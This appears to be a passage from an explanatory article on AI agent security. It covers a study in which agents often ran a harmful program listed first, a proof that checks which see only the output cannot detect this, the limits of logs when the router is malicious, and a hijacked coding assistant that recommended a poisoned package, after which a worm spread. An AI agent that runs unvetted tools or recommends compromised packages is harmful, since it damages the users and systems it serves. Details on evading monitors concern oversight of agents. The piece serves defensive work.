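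Across 20 models and 1,500 trials, agents ran the harmful program 167 times, and the output was correct every time. In 162 of these cases, the harmful program was first in the list. Many agents seemed to examine the first program, decide it would complete the task and run it.

Xu and colleagues also proved that no check of the output alone can detect the problem. Suppose a harmless run and a harmful run have the same request, input and output. A checker that sees only these must flag both runs with the same probability, *p*. If half the runs are harmful, the checker is right with probability

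½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½

which is no better than tossing a coin.

Seven of the models never ran the harmful program when they had alternatives, but they ran it in 55 of 175 trials when it was the only one available. So their perfect record came partly from having safer options rather than from recognising the danger. In one test with the harmful program listed first, requiring agents to compare all three programs reduced harmful runs from 27 in 60 to none. On two new kinds of task, the same requirement made almost no difference (25 harmful runs in 60, compared with 26).

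Logs can provide the missing evidence. The researchers exposed every forbidden effect by recording which program ran and what it did to files and network connections, but they knew in advance which effects to look for. A log of the report job would show only a normal lookup and a normal email.

A log also has to come from a place the attacker doesn't control, which rules out the harness's own log when the router is malicious. Unless software reads the log and intervenes immediately, the log only helps people understand the damage afterwards.

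### What standards and official bodies advise

The Model Context Protocol has rules on denying tool calls and distrusting annotations, but they don't ensure that a person sees an accurate description of the call. The Agent-to-Agent protocol is less strict. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, its specification gives no binding guidance on judging an agent card beyond checking its format.

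OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software risks, has published an Agentic Skills Top 10. Trent reported that the list rates malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical, and covers excessive permissions, weak isolation and untrusted outside instructions. The list names risks for developers to address but does not certify products. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised developers to limit the damage an attack can do.

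Trent advised running agents in containers with few permissions, keeping long-lived credentials away from them, and installing packages only from an approved list. He cited an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker took over a live coding-assistant session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package. A worm then spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories. An approved list could have blocked the package's installation despite the assistant's recommendation.

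He also advised turning off automatic updates wherever an agent doesn't fully verify them. That would have protected installed plug-ins from Plugin4Shell, but it also delays genuine fixes, so it makes most sense for teams that check for updates themselves.

Vendors and official advice disagree about who should do this checking. The protocol's rules are based on the assumption that some servers are hostile, but OpenCode's developers called malicious MCP servers "outside their threat model", and Anthropic used almost the same words about GhostApproval. Both vendors assume that users have already decided what to trust, so users who rely on the product to catch a hostile server may be expecting something the vendor never promised.
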